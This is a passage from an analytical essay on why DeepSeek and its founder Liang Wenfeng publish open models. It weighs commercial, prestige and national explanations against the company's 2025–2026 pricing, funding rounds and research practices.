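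Outside observers usually argue for only part of this case. ChinaTalk considers Liang's sense of mission sincere but argues that his patience also makes business sense, because a more capable model can take customers from rivals that built their products on older technology. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, read DeepSeek's August 2026 price rise as a further step towards commercialisation, but did not claim that Liang wants only money.

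A broader version of the argument does not depend on Liang's character. Karl Marx argued in *Capital* that competition forces every capitalist to keep expanding, whatever his private wishes, because firms that stop investing lose to those that continue. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a 2024 essay for the socialist magazine Jacobin, the journalist Garrison Lovely similarly blamed the AI race on companies competing for profit. By this argument, Liang could have been sincere in 2023 and still have had to sell shares in 2026, because richer rivals set the price of researchers and chips. But it poorly explains the lab's first three years, when High-Flyer was paying and Liang felt able to ignore most ways of making money.

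### When giving a model away pays

Liang's reasoning can be written as a formula:

expected return = chance of success × share kept × size of the market

Success here means building AGI, or something close to it, early enough to sell. The share kept is the part of the market's value that DeepSeek captures. Publishing the weights probably lowers this share, because other companies can sell the same model. Publishing them is profitable only if it raises the chance of success by a larger factor than it lowers the share.

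Suppose the market is worth $2 trillion. A closed DeepSeek would have a 2% chance of success and would keep 10% of the market if it succeeded, while an open one would keep only 5%. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Strategy | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 2% | $200bn | $4bn |
| Open, if openness helps a lot | 5% | $100bn | $5bn |
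| Open, if openness helps a little | 3% | $100bn | $3bn |

Because openness halves the share, it must double the chance of success, to 4%, to break even. The size of the market does not change this, since a $4 trillion market would double every return in the table and leave the ranking the same. So Liang's remark that even a small part of AI would be huge does not by itself show that giving up a larger part is good business.

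The remark makes more sense if Liang thinks that extra money hardly matters beyond some point. Someone who would be about as happy with $100 billion as with $200 billion should publish the weights even if doing so halves the payoff and raises the chance of success only from 2% to 3%. That is a reasonable preference for a person, but it doesn't maximise expected profit. To publish the weights for strictly commercial reasons, DeepSeek would need to believe that openness either greatly improves its chances or costs very little.

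There is some reason to think that releasing its models openly improves DeepSeek's chances of success. DeepSeek started as a small lab with a low chance, which is easier to double than a high one. Liang said he did not want to become the rival of any internet company, and those companies have less reason to fight a lab that gives its models away. But openness also helps competitors such as Moonshot, which borrowed V3's design and later released a model that scored higher than DeepSeek's best. Nobody outside the company can say whether the net effect on DeepSeek's chances is positive.

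The commercial case is stronger when it comes to costs, because openness may cost DeepSeek little. Liang told investors that he did not believe model companies could keep most of the profit in AI. He expected three or four serious Chinese competitors to remain, with margins depending on how well each controlled its costs. If competition would push down the price of a closed model anyway, publishing the weights gives up little. In the example, if openness reduced DeepSeek's share only from 10% to 9%, raising the chance of success from 2% to about 2.2% would make up for the loss.

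The same belief weakens the commercial reason to race. Liang said Anthropic had a first-mover advantage in coding agents but would probably lose it soon. If being first brings only a few months of higher prices, a company seeking profit has limited reason to spend heavily to be first.

### The 545% margin

At the end of February 2025, DeepSeek published its first detailed figures on the cost of running its models. The company calculated that V3 and R1 could have brought in $562,027 over one day against about $87,000 in chip costs, a profit of 545% on cost.

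The $562,027 was a theoretical figure, although ChinaTalk describes it as money that R1 earned. DeepSeek had priced every token at R1's rate, and it warned in its own post that actual revenue was substantially lower because V3 cost customers much less than R1, the website and app were free, and it gave discounts at night.

The cost figure was also narrow, because it left out research, training and salaries. DeepSeek valued its H800 chips at a rental rate of $2 an hour, the same rate it had assumed for V3's training run. At that rate, $87,000 pays for about 1,800 chips for a day.

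DeepSeek needed to collect only about 16% of its theoretical revenue to cover the cost of the chips that served its users, so it was probably making money on serving them, even with the free traffic included. The company as a whole may not have been profitable. A full year of theoretical revenue would have been $205 million, about a third of the $640 million a year that SemiAnalysis's estimates imply for hardware and operation.

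### The ten-month rule

In May 2026 Liang told investors that DeepSeek sets its API prices to recover in ten months what the equipment would cost on the open market. 李 and 温 quote him as saying this corresponds to roughly a sixfold profit.

He probably got six by assuming that a machine works for five years, which is six periods of ten months. Strictly, revenue would then be six times the cost of the equipment, and profit before research and salaries about five times. Equipment would take up about 17% of revenue, close to the roughly 15% in the February 2025 figures, although those used a rental price.

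The table shows what a machine would bring in over its life, as a multiple of its cost, if it recovers that cost in the first ten months. Six times the cost is the best case, because it requires the machine to earn as much in its fifth year as in its first, and the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly.

| Working life | Income stays level | Income falls 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
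| 3 years | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 years | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 5 years | 6.0 | 3.3 |

Even 2.6 times the cost of the equipment is a good return, so if DeepSeek kept to the rule, its low prices were still profitable. Liang called the profit "reasonable".

He also used the rule to explain why openness does not reduce DeepSeek's revenue. If DeepSeek spends $1 to process a given amount of text and charges $6, another company can download the same model but can undercut DeepSeek only if its own cost is below $6. Liang said outside companies could not manage this. If DeepSeek charged $100, a host with costs of $20 could easily take its customers. Open weights therefore cap DeepSeek's price at roughly the cost of the most efficient outside host, and Liang claims to charge less than that already.

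The claim is too strong as a general rule, because Microsoft and Amazon both chose to offer R1 on their cloud platforms. They may have been able to charge more because some customers prefer an established supplier. The claim also depends on DeepSeek staying far more efficient than anyone else, but in February 2025 DeepSeek gave away some of the software that made its models cheap to run. That is hard to explain commercially, because a company whose profits came from running open models more cheaply than others would want to keep that software to itself.

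Liang admitted that DeepSeek's prices were not the most profitable ones. He told investors that doubling them would make little difference to how many tokens customers used. If the elasticity ε were 0.1, for example, doubling the price would reduce usage by about 7% and raise revenue by 87%. A firm that believed this and cared only about profit would have raised its prices at once.

### The price cut and the price rise

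DeepSeek did raise its prices three months later. V4-Pro had gone on sale in April with a promotional discount, which the company promised in May to make permanent. Jiang (2026) reported in *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* that the discount was 75% and set off a new price war. At the end of June DeepSeek announced a surcharge for busy hours, then postponed it. In mid-August, before V4.1-Flash appeared, the company introduced peak pricing together with much higher basic rates.

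| V4-Pro, writing one million tokens | Price |
|---|---|
| List price in April, implied by the 75% discount | $3.48 |
| Discounted price, "permanent" from May | $0.87 |
| Busy-hour price announced in June | $1.77 |
| Busy hours from mid-August | $3.96 |
| Other hours from mid-August | $1.98 |

DeepSeek's new busy-hour price was 14% above the original April list price, and its price at other times was 43% below it. That is a much smaller change than Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* suggested when it described the end of cheap access. Global Times' *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization*, which carried Wang's comments, gives the busy hours as 9 am to noon and 2 pm to 6 pm in Beijing. The largest increase was for cached text, from 0.025 yuan per million tokens to 0.3 yuan in busy hours. Rereading 20 million tokens with a coding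 agent would have cost half a yuan before the change and 6 yuan after it, during busy hours.

DeepSeek said it was changing its prices "to allocate resources more reasonably", according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Increases Prices For AI Services By Multiple Times* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. That is plausible for a company short of chips. City News Service's *DeepSeek Hikes API Price Amid Rising Demand, Seeks US$7.4b Funding* cited a report from OpenCode, a platform for developers, that V4-Flash had processed 8 trillion tokens on 1 August, 5 trillion of them for people using free services. Charging half as much at night encourages customers to move work that can wait, but that incentive does not by itself explain why DeepSeek also more than doubled the price at quiet times, from $0.87 to $1.98.

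The August prices are also hard to reconcile with the ten-month rule. If $0.87 recovered the cost of the equipment in ten months, $3.96 would recover it in just over two. If the April list price of $3.48 met the rule instead, the discounted price of $0.87 would have taken 40 months. Liang described the rule to investors on 20 May, while the discount was in force. Either the rule was looser than he made it sound, or DeepSeek sold V4-Pro for less than the rule required all summer, perhaps to attract customers.

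Companies often sell cheaply to win customers and then charge more, and the August price rise is the best evidence in the pricing record for the commercial explanation. But in mid-September V4.1-Flash took over V4-Pro's customers, at $1.20 for the same amount of writing in busy hours. A company trying to make the most money from its existing customers would have had little reason to replace its expensive model with a cheaper one after a month.

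### Why DeepSeek needed outside money

Liang gave investors two reasons for raising money in 2026, and the more important to him was keeping his staff. 华尔街见闻 reports that he said team stability was the one interest he would not compromise on, and that the funding was meant to protect it. A summary of the transcript by the Chinese business site Huxiu adds that DeepSeek was losing far fewer people than its competitors and that the round had greatly reduced the risk. The extracts from the transcript do not include an explanation of how outside money helps, but a likely reason is that it puts a price on the company. A researcher offered shares in a listed rival can compare them with DeepSeek shares only if someone has recently bought DeepSeek shares at a known price.

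The other reason was compute. Liang said the largest American models used about 800 billion active parameters, while the largest Chinese ones used tens of billions. He estimated that training a model as large as the American ones would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting those needed for research. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train one even if it spent all of the roughly 50 billion yuan it was raising. Investors who heard this could hardly have expected their money to close the gap with the leading American labs.

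Liang was less convinced that money would help with preparing training data. People have to write and check the best examples by hand, and he said half of his core researchers were working on this. He said DeepSeek needed more time for it and already had enough capital to expand the work as fast as possible.

High-Flyer's fees could not have paid for a much larger lab. *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, a Reuters story reprinted in The Standard, linked the decision to take outside money to growing pressure from ByteDance and well-funded start-ups such as Moonshot and Z.AI. Of the evidence on record, this best fits the argument that competition turns even a reluctant founder into an ordinary capitalist.

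### The June round

DeepSeek raised just over 50 billion yuan in June, about $7.4 billion. 华尔街见闻 lists the main contributions:

- Liang himself: 20 billion yuan
- Tencent: 10 billion yuan
- The battery maker CATL: 5 billion yuan
- The games company NetEase, the retailer JD and the investment firm IDG Capital: 3 billion yuan each
- China's national AI industry investment fund: 1 billion yuan

The price put DeepSeek's value at about 367.5 billion yuan before the new money. Outside investors together bought only around 7% of the company.

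Liang himself contributed 20 billion yuan to the round. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, cited a source who said that leading the round would let him keep steering the company after outsiders came in. His contribution was more than three times the highest estimate of High-Flyer's fee income for all of 2025, so he must have had large reserves or been able to borrow heavily. That makes it more believable that he could pay for the larger stock of chips that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had.

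The investors accepted unusually weak rights. Most got no votes, and most reportedly agreed not to sell for five years. An investor who bought on those terms in June 2026 could not take a profit until 2031, even if the company went public sooner. By 2026 DeepSeek was famous enough to find investors willing to do without the quick exit that venture capital firms had wanted in 2023.

### The leak and the second round

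DeepSeek began talking to investors about a second round within weeks. Fan and Li reported that the company was aiming to raise at least 10 billion yuan at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the new money. It then suspended the talks, partly because Liang was angry that the transcript had leaked.

The pause lasted about two weeks. By early August DeepSeek was seeking 50 billion yuan, according to City News Service. *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, another Bloomberg story, carried by The Straits Times, reported that the company later increased its target to 80 billion yuan and raised about 100 billion. *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, from 世界新聞網, which is published by a Chinese-language newspaper in North America, cited company filings showing a final total of 105.5 billion yuan, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan including the new money.

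DeepSeek stopped funding talks over an embarrassing leak, which a company in urgent need of cash would not have done. It seems to have lost nothing by stopping them, since it eventually raised ten times its original minimum. 世界新聞網 reported that its investors accepted barely negotiable terms and received limited information about the company.

The filings list 31 new investors. Tencent and CATL are among them again, with about 10 billion yuan each, and so are two state-owned telephone companies and the phone maker Vivo. CITIC Securities, the bank DeepSeek has hired to prepare its stock listing, invested about 8 billion yuan through an investment arm, which gives it an interest in the listing beyond its fees.

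Liang apparently did not buy shares this time. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) reported that his stake fell from 81.65% in June to 67.4%. The 21.1% increase in the number of shares accounts for the whole fall (81.65 / 1.211 = 67.4).

### Revenue and the planned listing

DeepSeek does not publish accounts, so what is known about its revenue comes from Liang's remarks to investors. In May he spoke of earning perhaps a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026. In September he told investors that annualised revenue had reached $1 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal story that Mint reprinted. Annualised revenue is usually one recent month's sales multiplied by 12, so $1 billion would mean sales of about $83 million in a month.

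That is an impressive rise if it is accurate, but Liang gave the figure at a favorable time. He was speaking soon after the August price increase, and depending on which month he used, the figure may include V4-Pro sales at prices that customers stopped paying within weeks. He was also raising money at the time. An audit would settle the matter, and DeepSeek would have to publish audited accounts before going public.

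According to Huxiu's summary, Liang said in May that annual revenue of $1 billion would cover all of DeepSeek's costs, including research. The company was therefore spending, or expected soon to spend, less than $1 billion a year. At that rate, the $22 billion it raised in 2026 would last two decades. DeepSeek evidently plans to spend far more than it did in May, so the September revenue does not mean that it is profitable. The Journal reported that it was building up its computing capacity with Chinese chips, and Bloomberg reported that it had begun to spend more aggressively on data centres.

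At Bloomberg's estimated valuation of $86 billion, investors were paying about 86 times DeepSeek's annualised revenue. They can do well only if revenue grows many times over. Liang also offered them a fallback. If AI stopped improving, he said, DeepSeek could put all its effort into selling access to its models, which would be enough to support a listed company.

In September DeepSeek hired a finance chief, the former venture capitalist Yan Wentao, and in October the Journal reported that it was speeding up its plans and hoped to list in Shanghai early in 2027. AI stocks then fell sharply around the world after Anthropic's record share sale in November. The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that China's securities regulator had informally told banks about pausing new listings. DeepSeek has just raised $15 billion,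 so it can afford to wait.

### What changed in 2026 and what did not

By November 2026 DeepSeek had largely abandoned the rule against fundraising, listing and commercialisation that commentators had attributed to Liang. It had raised money twice, hired a bank for a listing and was making perhaps $1 billion a year. It had outside shareholders, a finance chief and a pricing scheme designed to get more out of scarce chips. On these facts alone, it would be hard to tell DeepSeek from any other technology company preparing to go public.

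Its research and release policies changed much less. It released V4.1-Flash on the same open terms as V4, and released an improved version in October, after securing most or all of its new money. Liang told investors in May that a full turn to commerce was a very long way off, and that discussing products and business plans during the previous three years would have been a waste of time. He also ruled out work on video generation and 3D graphics, where other companies were already selling products, because he considered them irrelevant to AGI.

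DeepSeek may have given up the most money in early 2025, when its app was the most popular in the United States and China. Liang said the company did not try to keep those users or earn money from them. At one point it did not even want to maintain the service, but the users would not leave. This can be defended commercially, because every chip that serves a free user is unavailable for research, and an app needs advertising, moderation and staff. But Tencent and ByteDance became two of the richest companies in China by gathering huge audiences first and working out how to make money from them later. For a company seeking profit, passing up that opportunity is much odder than keeping API prices low.

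The main weakness of the commercial explanation is that even this can be explained as patience. If any sacrifice counts as an investment in later profit, no conduct could count against the explanation. It is testable only if it rules something out. A profit-seeker should not keep giving away software that helps other companies undercut it, and it should not hold prices below what customers would readily pay unless it gains something by doing so. DeepSeek kept giving away such software in 2025 and, by Liang's own account, held its prices below that level until August 2026. The August price increase fits the commercial explanation well, and so would a decision to keep the weights of V4.1-Pro private once the larger model is ready.

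### Whether the investors can steer

Those who doubt the commercial explanation point to the terms on which DeepSeek took the money. Outsiders in the second round bought their stakes through a limited partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan. They share the gains, but the managing partner, a company 99% owned by Liang, makes the decisions, including how to vote. 世界新聞網 reported that most outside investors other than the national fund have no votes, and that DeepSeek set up this arrangement to protect the independence of its research. Some state-owned investors stayed out because they would not accept it.

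The partnership Chengyan holds about 17% of DeepSeek. If Liang's company votes all of those shares, he controls nearly 85% of the votes with a 67.4% stake. Chinese company law requires a two-thirds majority for major decisions such as changing a company's articles or merging it. Liang's own shares are just enough, but selling new shares in a listing would take him below two-thirds. Controlling the partnership's votes would give him a comfortable margin.

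The terms largely rule out one version of the commercial explanation, in which shareholders push a reluctant founder to go faster. They are much weaker evidence of what Liang himself wants. Mark Zuckerberg and the founders of Google also kept voting control when their companies went public, and both companies became extremely profitable. A founder with control can ignore short-term profit to pursue long-term profit, scientific credit or the national interest.

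Investors without votes still have some influence, and Liang could start thinking about revenue without taking orders from Tencent. DeepSeek raised money twice in five months and will need to do so again if it wants to train models as large as the American ones, which gives it a reason to keep its existing investors happy. Liang has also said that keeping his team together is his most important interest, and if his researchers hold shares, they will care about the share price too.

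## The prestige explanation: curiosity, credit and respect

University scientists routinely publish their results freely, and their careers depend on whether other scientists notice. According to the prestige explanation, DeepSeek's researchers publish for much the same reasons, and Liang lets them because he shares their motives.

### Liang's account

In 2023 Liang gave Yu two examples of what made him curious. One was a conjecture that human thinking is mostly a language process, in which case human-like AI might grow out of a language model. He said that learning whether this was true would be the exciting part. The other was GPT-4, which he thought still held many mysteries that his team could study while reproducing it. He compared the work to programmers writing code for open-source projects even when they are tired after a long day. In the same interview, he made a similar point by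 comparing High-Flyer's chips to a family piano.

Curiosity explains why people do research, but not why they publish it. In 2024, Liang gave a separate reason for publishing. In ChinaTalk's translation, he called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it "earns us respect". He claimed that the company lost nothing by publishing papers, and that engineers feel a great sense of accomplishment when others build on their work. He also wanted both DeepSeek and China to contribute to the technology instead of living off other people's research.

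DeepSeek was already earning that respect eight months before most people outside the field had heard of it. Waves reported that SemiAnalysis's chief analyst thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year, and that Andrew Carr, who had worked at OpenAI, used the paper's training set-up for his own models.

Liang thought it was fine for researchers to want rewards. His father taught at a primary school in Guangdong in the 1990s, when it was easy to make money there, and parents who visited the family thought studying was useless. Liang told Waves that people's attitudes would change once society let those who do difficult, original research achieve "fame and fortune".

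### How science rewards being first

A discovery is hard to sell because anyone can use it once it is public, and using it doesn't use it up. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) contrast two ways of rewarding discoveries. In technology, companies keep knowledge private and earn money from it, while in science, researchers make it public and whoever publishes first gets the credit, which economists call the rule of priority.

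Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a New Economics of Science*, explain why the rule of crediting whoever publishes first works. Outsiders cannot easily tell how hard a scientist is working, but they can see who published first. Repeating a discovery adds little, so it brings little credit. Since scientists can claim a discovery only by disclosing it, they gain a reputation by giving up their exclusive hold on it. In a later primer, *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, David adds that rapid disclosure lets other researchers quickly discard unreliable findings and combine sound ones with what they already know.

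An AI lab that wanted this kind of credit would publish quickly and in detail even if it had nothing to sell. It would also have a reason to race. Suppose two labs work on the same problem, each would need 12 months on average if it worked alone, and whichever solves it first publishes the answer. If a lab solves such problems at a rate of *a* per year and its rival at a rate of *b*, and a solution is equally likely to come at any moment, then:

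chance of being first = a ÷ (a + b)

average wait for the answer, in years = 1 ÷ (a + b)

| Situation | Lab's chance of being first | Average wait for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The lab works alone | 100% | 12 months |
| An equally fast rival joins | 50% | 6 months |
| The lab then works 50% faster | 60% | 4.8 months |
| The rival speeds up as much | 50% | 4 months |

A lab that wants credit loses half its chance of getting it when a rival appears, and can win some of that chance back only by working faster. A lab that just wants to know the answer benefits from a rival, because the answer comes in half the time. It also has less reason to hurry than it would alone. Working 50% faster saves a lone lab four months, but saves a lab with a rival only 1.2 months.

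Most researchers probably fall between these two cases, since many want to solve the problem themselves and would be disappointed to read someone else's answer. Stephan and Levin (1996) list money, love of puzzles and interest in priority as separate incentives for scientists.

Scientific credit does not pay for equipment. In *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, Dasgupta and David (1985) concluded that open science would always need public subsidy, because its goals conflict with those of people who profit from discoveries. DeepSeek was subsidized privately, by High-Flyer's fees, for three years.

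### Why programmers write free software

Open-source programmers often work without pay. Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, explain this without assuming that programmers are unusually generous. Programmers may want to fix a problem in software they use themselves, or they may enjoy the work. Later they may get job offers, financial backing or the esteem of other programmers. These later rewards are larger when the right people can see the work, when effort makes a clear difference to the result and when the result is good evidence of talent.

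The journalist Virginia Postrel, writing about their research, gives the example of Linus Torvalds, who released the free operating system Linux as a graduate student in Finland and later became a highly paid executive at a Silicon Valley start-up. Less famous programmers benefited too. In the Apache open-source projects between 1998 and 2002, programmers who rose through the community's ranks had wages 13% to 27% higher, depending on the rank.

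The theory fits DeepSeek imperfectly, because the company pays its researchers and gives up its exclusive rights to their work. But the researchers benefit from publishing, since they keep the credit when they change employers. Xinmin Weekly (2025) credited V3's 53-page technical report to Liang, Luo Fuli and others, and Luo later worked on AI models at the phone maker Xiaomi. Liang's claim that the company loses nothing by publishing overlooks that rivals can use papers to decide whom to hire.

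DeepSeek spreads credit widely, perhaps partly for this reason. The V3 report lists contributors alphabetically within each role and includes the people who labelled data. The R1 paper gives more individual credit by listing core contributors first.

### What DeepSeek published

R1 is the best example of DeepSeek winning credit by publishing. OpenAI had released an early version of o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it trained the model. DeepSeek presumably found its method later than OpenAI did, but it was among the first to publish one that worked at that level, and it received most of the scientific credit. A lab with fewer chips than its rivals is unlikely to reach a new capability first, but if the leaders keep their methods secret, it has a much better chance of winning recognition by being the first to explain one.

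Moonshot published its own reasoning paper on the same day, so the contest for priority was close. No published evidence shows that DeepSeek knew Moonshot's paper was coming or hurried to publish first.

DeepSeek also published findings that earned it little credit. The original R1 paper has a section on two methods that the team tried without success. One scored each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, and the other searched through many possible lines of reasoning. Reporting such failures can save other labs months of work, which fits a wish to advance the field better than a wish to beat competitors.

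R1 was already famous when *Nature* published its paper in September 2025. DeepSeek had gone through months of peer review and answered the referees' questions about its data. Publication in the journal probably brought in few customers, but it gave the paper a standing among scientists that a company report lacks.

DeepSeek has asked for little public recognition in its licences. Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires companies that build products on the model to display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3". The MIT License that covers DeepSeek's model requires only that people who copy the model keep the copyright notice, so anyone can put it inside a product without telling customers whose it is.

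DeepSeek's decision to keep HAI-LLM private is harder to interpret. Scientists sometimes publish a result but keep the tools that will help them get the next one, and a company protecting its business would do the same.

### Products that DeepSeek neglected

DeepSeek had a chance to pursue fame with the general public in early 2025, when its app topped the American download chart. According to Gelonghui's text of the May 2026 transcript, Liang told investors that this success was "not in our script" and that his team had only wanted to make the technology good.

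He said a few people were enough to maintain the API, with no sales or customer service staff. DeepSeek left many of its products incomplete. He also described hallucinations, or confident false statements by language models, as a product problem that better post-training could reduce, but he did not consider this a priority. Someone who relies on a chatbot for facts would probably disagree, and R1's weak score for factual recall suggests that the neglect hurts its accuracy.

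This conduct is good evidence that DeepSeek does not care much about popularity. It is weaker evidence about whether DeepSeek wants credit from researchers, who judge a lab by its papers and models rather than its app's features.

Liang's staff do care whether people use their work. He told investors that DeepSeek had once priced a new model high because it expected too much demand, and the team was unhappy. When he cut the price to a quarter, which matches the 75% discount on V4-Pro, many employees cheered in the company's group chat. They were probably thinking both of their reputation and of people who could not afford the higher price. Even so, DeepSeek raised the busy-hour price above its original level in August.

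### Half the week for their own research

In the transcript, Liang divides work at DeepSeek into two parts. The first, which the company calls "proper business", is work that everyone has to coordinate, such as releasing V4. He tries to keep this to at most half of each person's time. In the rest of their time, employees research whatever they think is important, without targets or approval, as long as DeepSeek has enough computing power.

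In 2024 he described a similar system to Waves, saying that anyone on the team could use the training cluster without asking permission. Multi-head latent attention came out of that system. While summarising how attention methods had developed, a young researcher thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team around the idea and spent months getting it to work.

Liang also said that his staff rarely work overtime. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with China's "996" culture of working from 9 am to 9 pm, six days a week. Liang told investors that this was because people need a relaxed environment to think of new ideas, and because DeepSeek takes on so few projects that there is not much extra work to do. ChinaTalk reports that he once said a person can concentrate for only six to eight hours a day.

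All this comes from Liang, who described the half-time limit as a hope. In May, half of his core researchers were preparing training data by hand, which few of them would choose to do for fun. He also said he was reorganising the company because many projects could not move forward without a clearer structure. Some departments would get a strict hierarchy, while others would stay loose. The account therefore probably fits the small lab of 2024 better than the company now preparing to go public.

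If the description of DeepSeek's short working day is broadly accurate, it is evidence against an intense race for priority, because researchers who fear that a rival will publish first usually work late. Liang could reply that tired people have fewer good ideas, so long hours would not help DeepSeek win such a race.

### Respect as a way to recruit

Critics of the prestige explanation can accept everything above and still say that DeepSeek is pursuing profit. Waves asked Liang in 2024 what would protect a company that gives away its inventions. He said its advantage was its team, which learns by doing the work and can do it again. He thought the best researchers wanted to work on the hardest problems, and that China had offered them so few that their talent went unrecognised. On this reading, credit helps DeepSeek attract and keep researchers, as pay does.

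He was more explicit with investors in 2026, saying that openness and low prices please the staff and hold the company together, which improves its chance of building AGI. He claimed that DeepSeek's people were no cleverer than those elsewhere, but that how it organised and motivated them gave it an advantage in talent over companies that exist to sell products.

Giving researchers public credit is unlikely to pay for itself through lower salaries alone. Companies that let their scientists publish tend to pay them less, but if DeepSeek had 150 staff costing $45 million a year, paying them a fifth less would save only $9 million a year. That is small compared with the $205 million a year that DeepSeek could in theory have earned from its models in early 2025, and a closed model might have earned more. Openness makes business sense as a recruiting method only if it attracts or keeps a few people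 whom money could not. Money still seems to have mattered to them, since Liang said the share options tied to the 2026 funding made his most important staff more likely to stay.

The objection also depends on part of the prestige explanation, because credit can reward researchers only if they want it. A profit-seeking owner could employ people who care about recognition and let them publish to keep them happy. Whether DeepSeek is such a company depends on what Liang wants.

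### How far to believe Liang

Liang has explained openness differently to different audiences. In a 2024 interview that young researchers were likely to read, he called it cultural. In 2026, speaking to people who were buying shares, he called it a strategy that would help the business. Each answer suited its audience, so neither is strong evidence of his motives.

He admitted to investors that he was not looking for reasons to behave as he did, because he would have behaved that way anyway. This admission did not help him sell shares. He also presented openness first as part of the company's vision and then as good for business. Salespeople usually begin with the business case, although investors who admired DeepSeek may have liked hearing about the vision.

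TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026), published two days after the meeting and two months before the leak, confirms the gist of what Liang told investors, reporting that he put open-source AGI research ahead of commercialisation. Its financial details were less reliable, because it overstated the round by about 20 billion yuan and wrongly expected Alibaba to be a lead investor, and even an accurate report could show only what Liang said.

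In Lazarus (2025), *How DeepSeek's millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek to one of tech's hottest players*, colleagues say that neither wealth nor fame motivates him, while peers say he once spoke of wanting the respect of the American-dominated technology world. Both accounts can be true if he wants engineers to respect DeepSeek but doesn't care whether strangers recognise him.

Liang also plays down individual talent. When Waves quoted Jack Clark's praise of DeepSeek's staff, he replied that they were mostly new graduates, doctoral students and people a few years out of university. He told investors that he preferred a story about ordinary people doing something extraordinary to one about geniuses. This fits the curiosity explanation better than a wish for personal glory, but he may also have had practical reasons, since celebrating star employees would show rivals whom to recruit.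 ChinaTalk thinks he is also trying to protect DeepSeek from the attention that comes with being a symbol of the contest between the United States and China.

Liang's conduct is better evidence than his words, especially where he stood to lose by it. DeepSeek gave up a huge audience, published methods that its rivals later used, and reported its failures. Liang bore much of the loss because he owned most of the company.

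### Curiosity needs no rival

If curiosity alone drove DeepSeek, it would welcome a rival's success. Some of Liang's statements fit that. He told investors he was willing to help anyone, including Alibaba, Z.AI and Moonshot, and would explain how to reproduce one of DeepSeek's models if a competitor could not. Scientists who want credit also like others to reproduce their results, because it confirms their claims, but they have no reason to help a competitor get ahead of them. Liang added that DeepSeek might not have the time or staff to help, and no outsider has documented how often it does.

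Curiosity does not explain why DeepSeek has gone to great trouble to publish, or why Liang has kept the lab on a narrow path towards AGI, since people who follow their curiosity tend to wander. It may explain the lab's research better than its openness, which may owe more to a wish for credit. Liang gave investors another motive for openness, what he called a very great goodwill towards the world. Goodwill would also explain the permissive licences, since someone who wants to be useful does not need the credit.

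The wish for credit is the only one of these motives that gives DeepSeek a reason to race. Liang has talked about earning respect, but in the 2024 interview he linked it to contributing, which a lab can do without being first.

DeepSeek's response to a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability of a model to keep learning after its release, may show which motive is stronger. Liang told investors that continual learning was the next big problem and that nobody had a good method yet. He said DeepSeek did not need to assign many people or chips to it, because it mainly needed ideas. In a garbled passage that seems to be about the same problem, he compared the work to a lucky draw that anyone can enter. If a DeepSeek researcher finds a method, a lab that wanted credit would publish it immediately, while a lab that wanted profit would be tempted to keep it for its own models. If another lab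 publishes first and DeepSeek is driven by curiosity, it would simply start using the method.

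## The national explanation: China's standing and the role of the state

People can want credit for their country as well as for themselves, and Liang has said openly that he wants it for China. The national explanation begins with that wish, but people who argue for it often merge three claims:

- **National feeling:** Liang wants China to originate technology, and he runs DeepSeek with that in mind.
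- **State direction:** officials decide what DeepSeek does, or strongly influence it.
- **An imposed race:** governments and investors treat DeepSeek as China's entry in a contest with the United States, which draws the company in whether or not Liang wants to compete.

The claim that patriotism motivates a founder and the claim that the state pressures him need separate evidence. A patriotic founder might resist officials whose demands slowed his research, and officials might pressure a founder who did not care about China's standing.

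### Following and originating

Liang told Waves in 2024 that Chinese AI "can't be in the position of following forever". He thought the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation, rather than the one or two years people usually cite. A company can shorten that delay by copying faster, without originating anything.

In ChinaTalk's translation, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that Chinese companies had taken almost no part in real innovation during 30 years of computing. They had waited at home for better hardware and software every 18 months, as if Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, fell out of the sky. He thought they were treating AI's scaling law, the finding that models improve predictably with more data and computing, the same way. He said generations of engineers in Western-led communities had worked to produce both, and he wanted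 China to start contributing.

Liang also had a practical reason to want original work. He estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much computing as the world's best labs to get the same result, because their model designs and training methods doubled the amount and their less efficient use of data doubled it again. American rules also limited the chips they could buy. Better designs such as multi-head latent attention helped China's reputation and saved DeepSeek money.

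He applied the same argument to chips. He said Nvidia led because a whole Western community of researchers and companies could see the next generation of technology coming and had a roadmap for it. Many Chinese chip projects struggled because they lacked such a community and got their information second-hand. Some people in China, he said, had to work at the frontier themselves.

Liang said this two years before DeepSeek had a state shareholder to please, so it is good evidence of national feeling. But the feeling he expressed was mild. He praised Western engineers, spoke of joining a "global innovation wave", and did not say that China should overtake the United States. DeepSeek's licences give American companies the same rights as Chinese ones. Someone whose main aim was a Chinese victory would have had reason to keep the best methods in China, though he might also have hoped free models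 would make foreign developers depend on Chinese technology.

### "Historic mission" or "historic opportunity"

The May 2026 transcript contains more talk of China's place in the industry, mostly about chips. ChinaTalk thinks Liang has partly settled into the role of national champion, and reports that phrases like "historic mission" slip out when he describes how China will escape its dependence on foreign hardware. But two Chinese-language accounts, United Daily News' *DeepSeek內部交流會談話曝光* and Huxiu's summary, report that he called the replacement of foreign AI chips a "historic opportunity". That phrase suggests a chance for investors to profit rather than a duty to the country, so "historic mission" is weak evidence of patriotism unless the original Chinese supports it.

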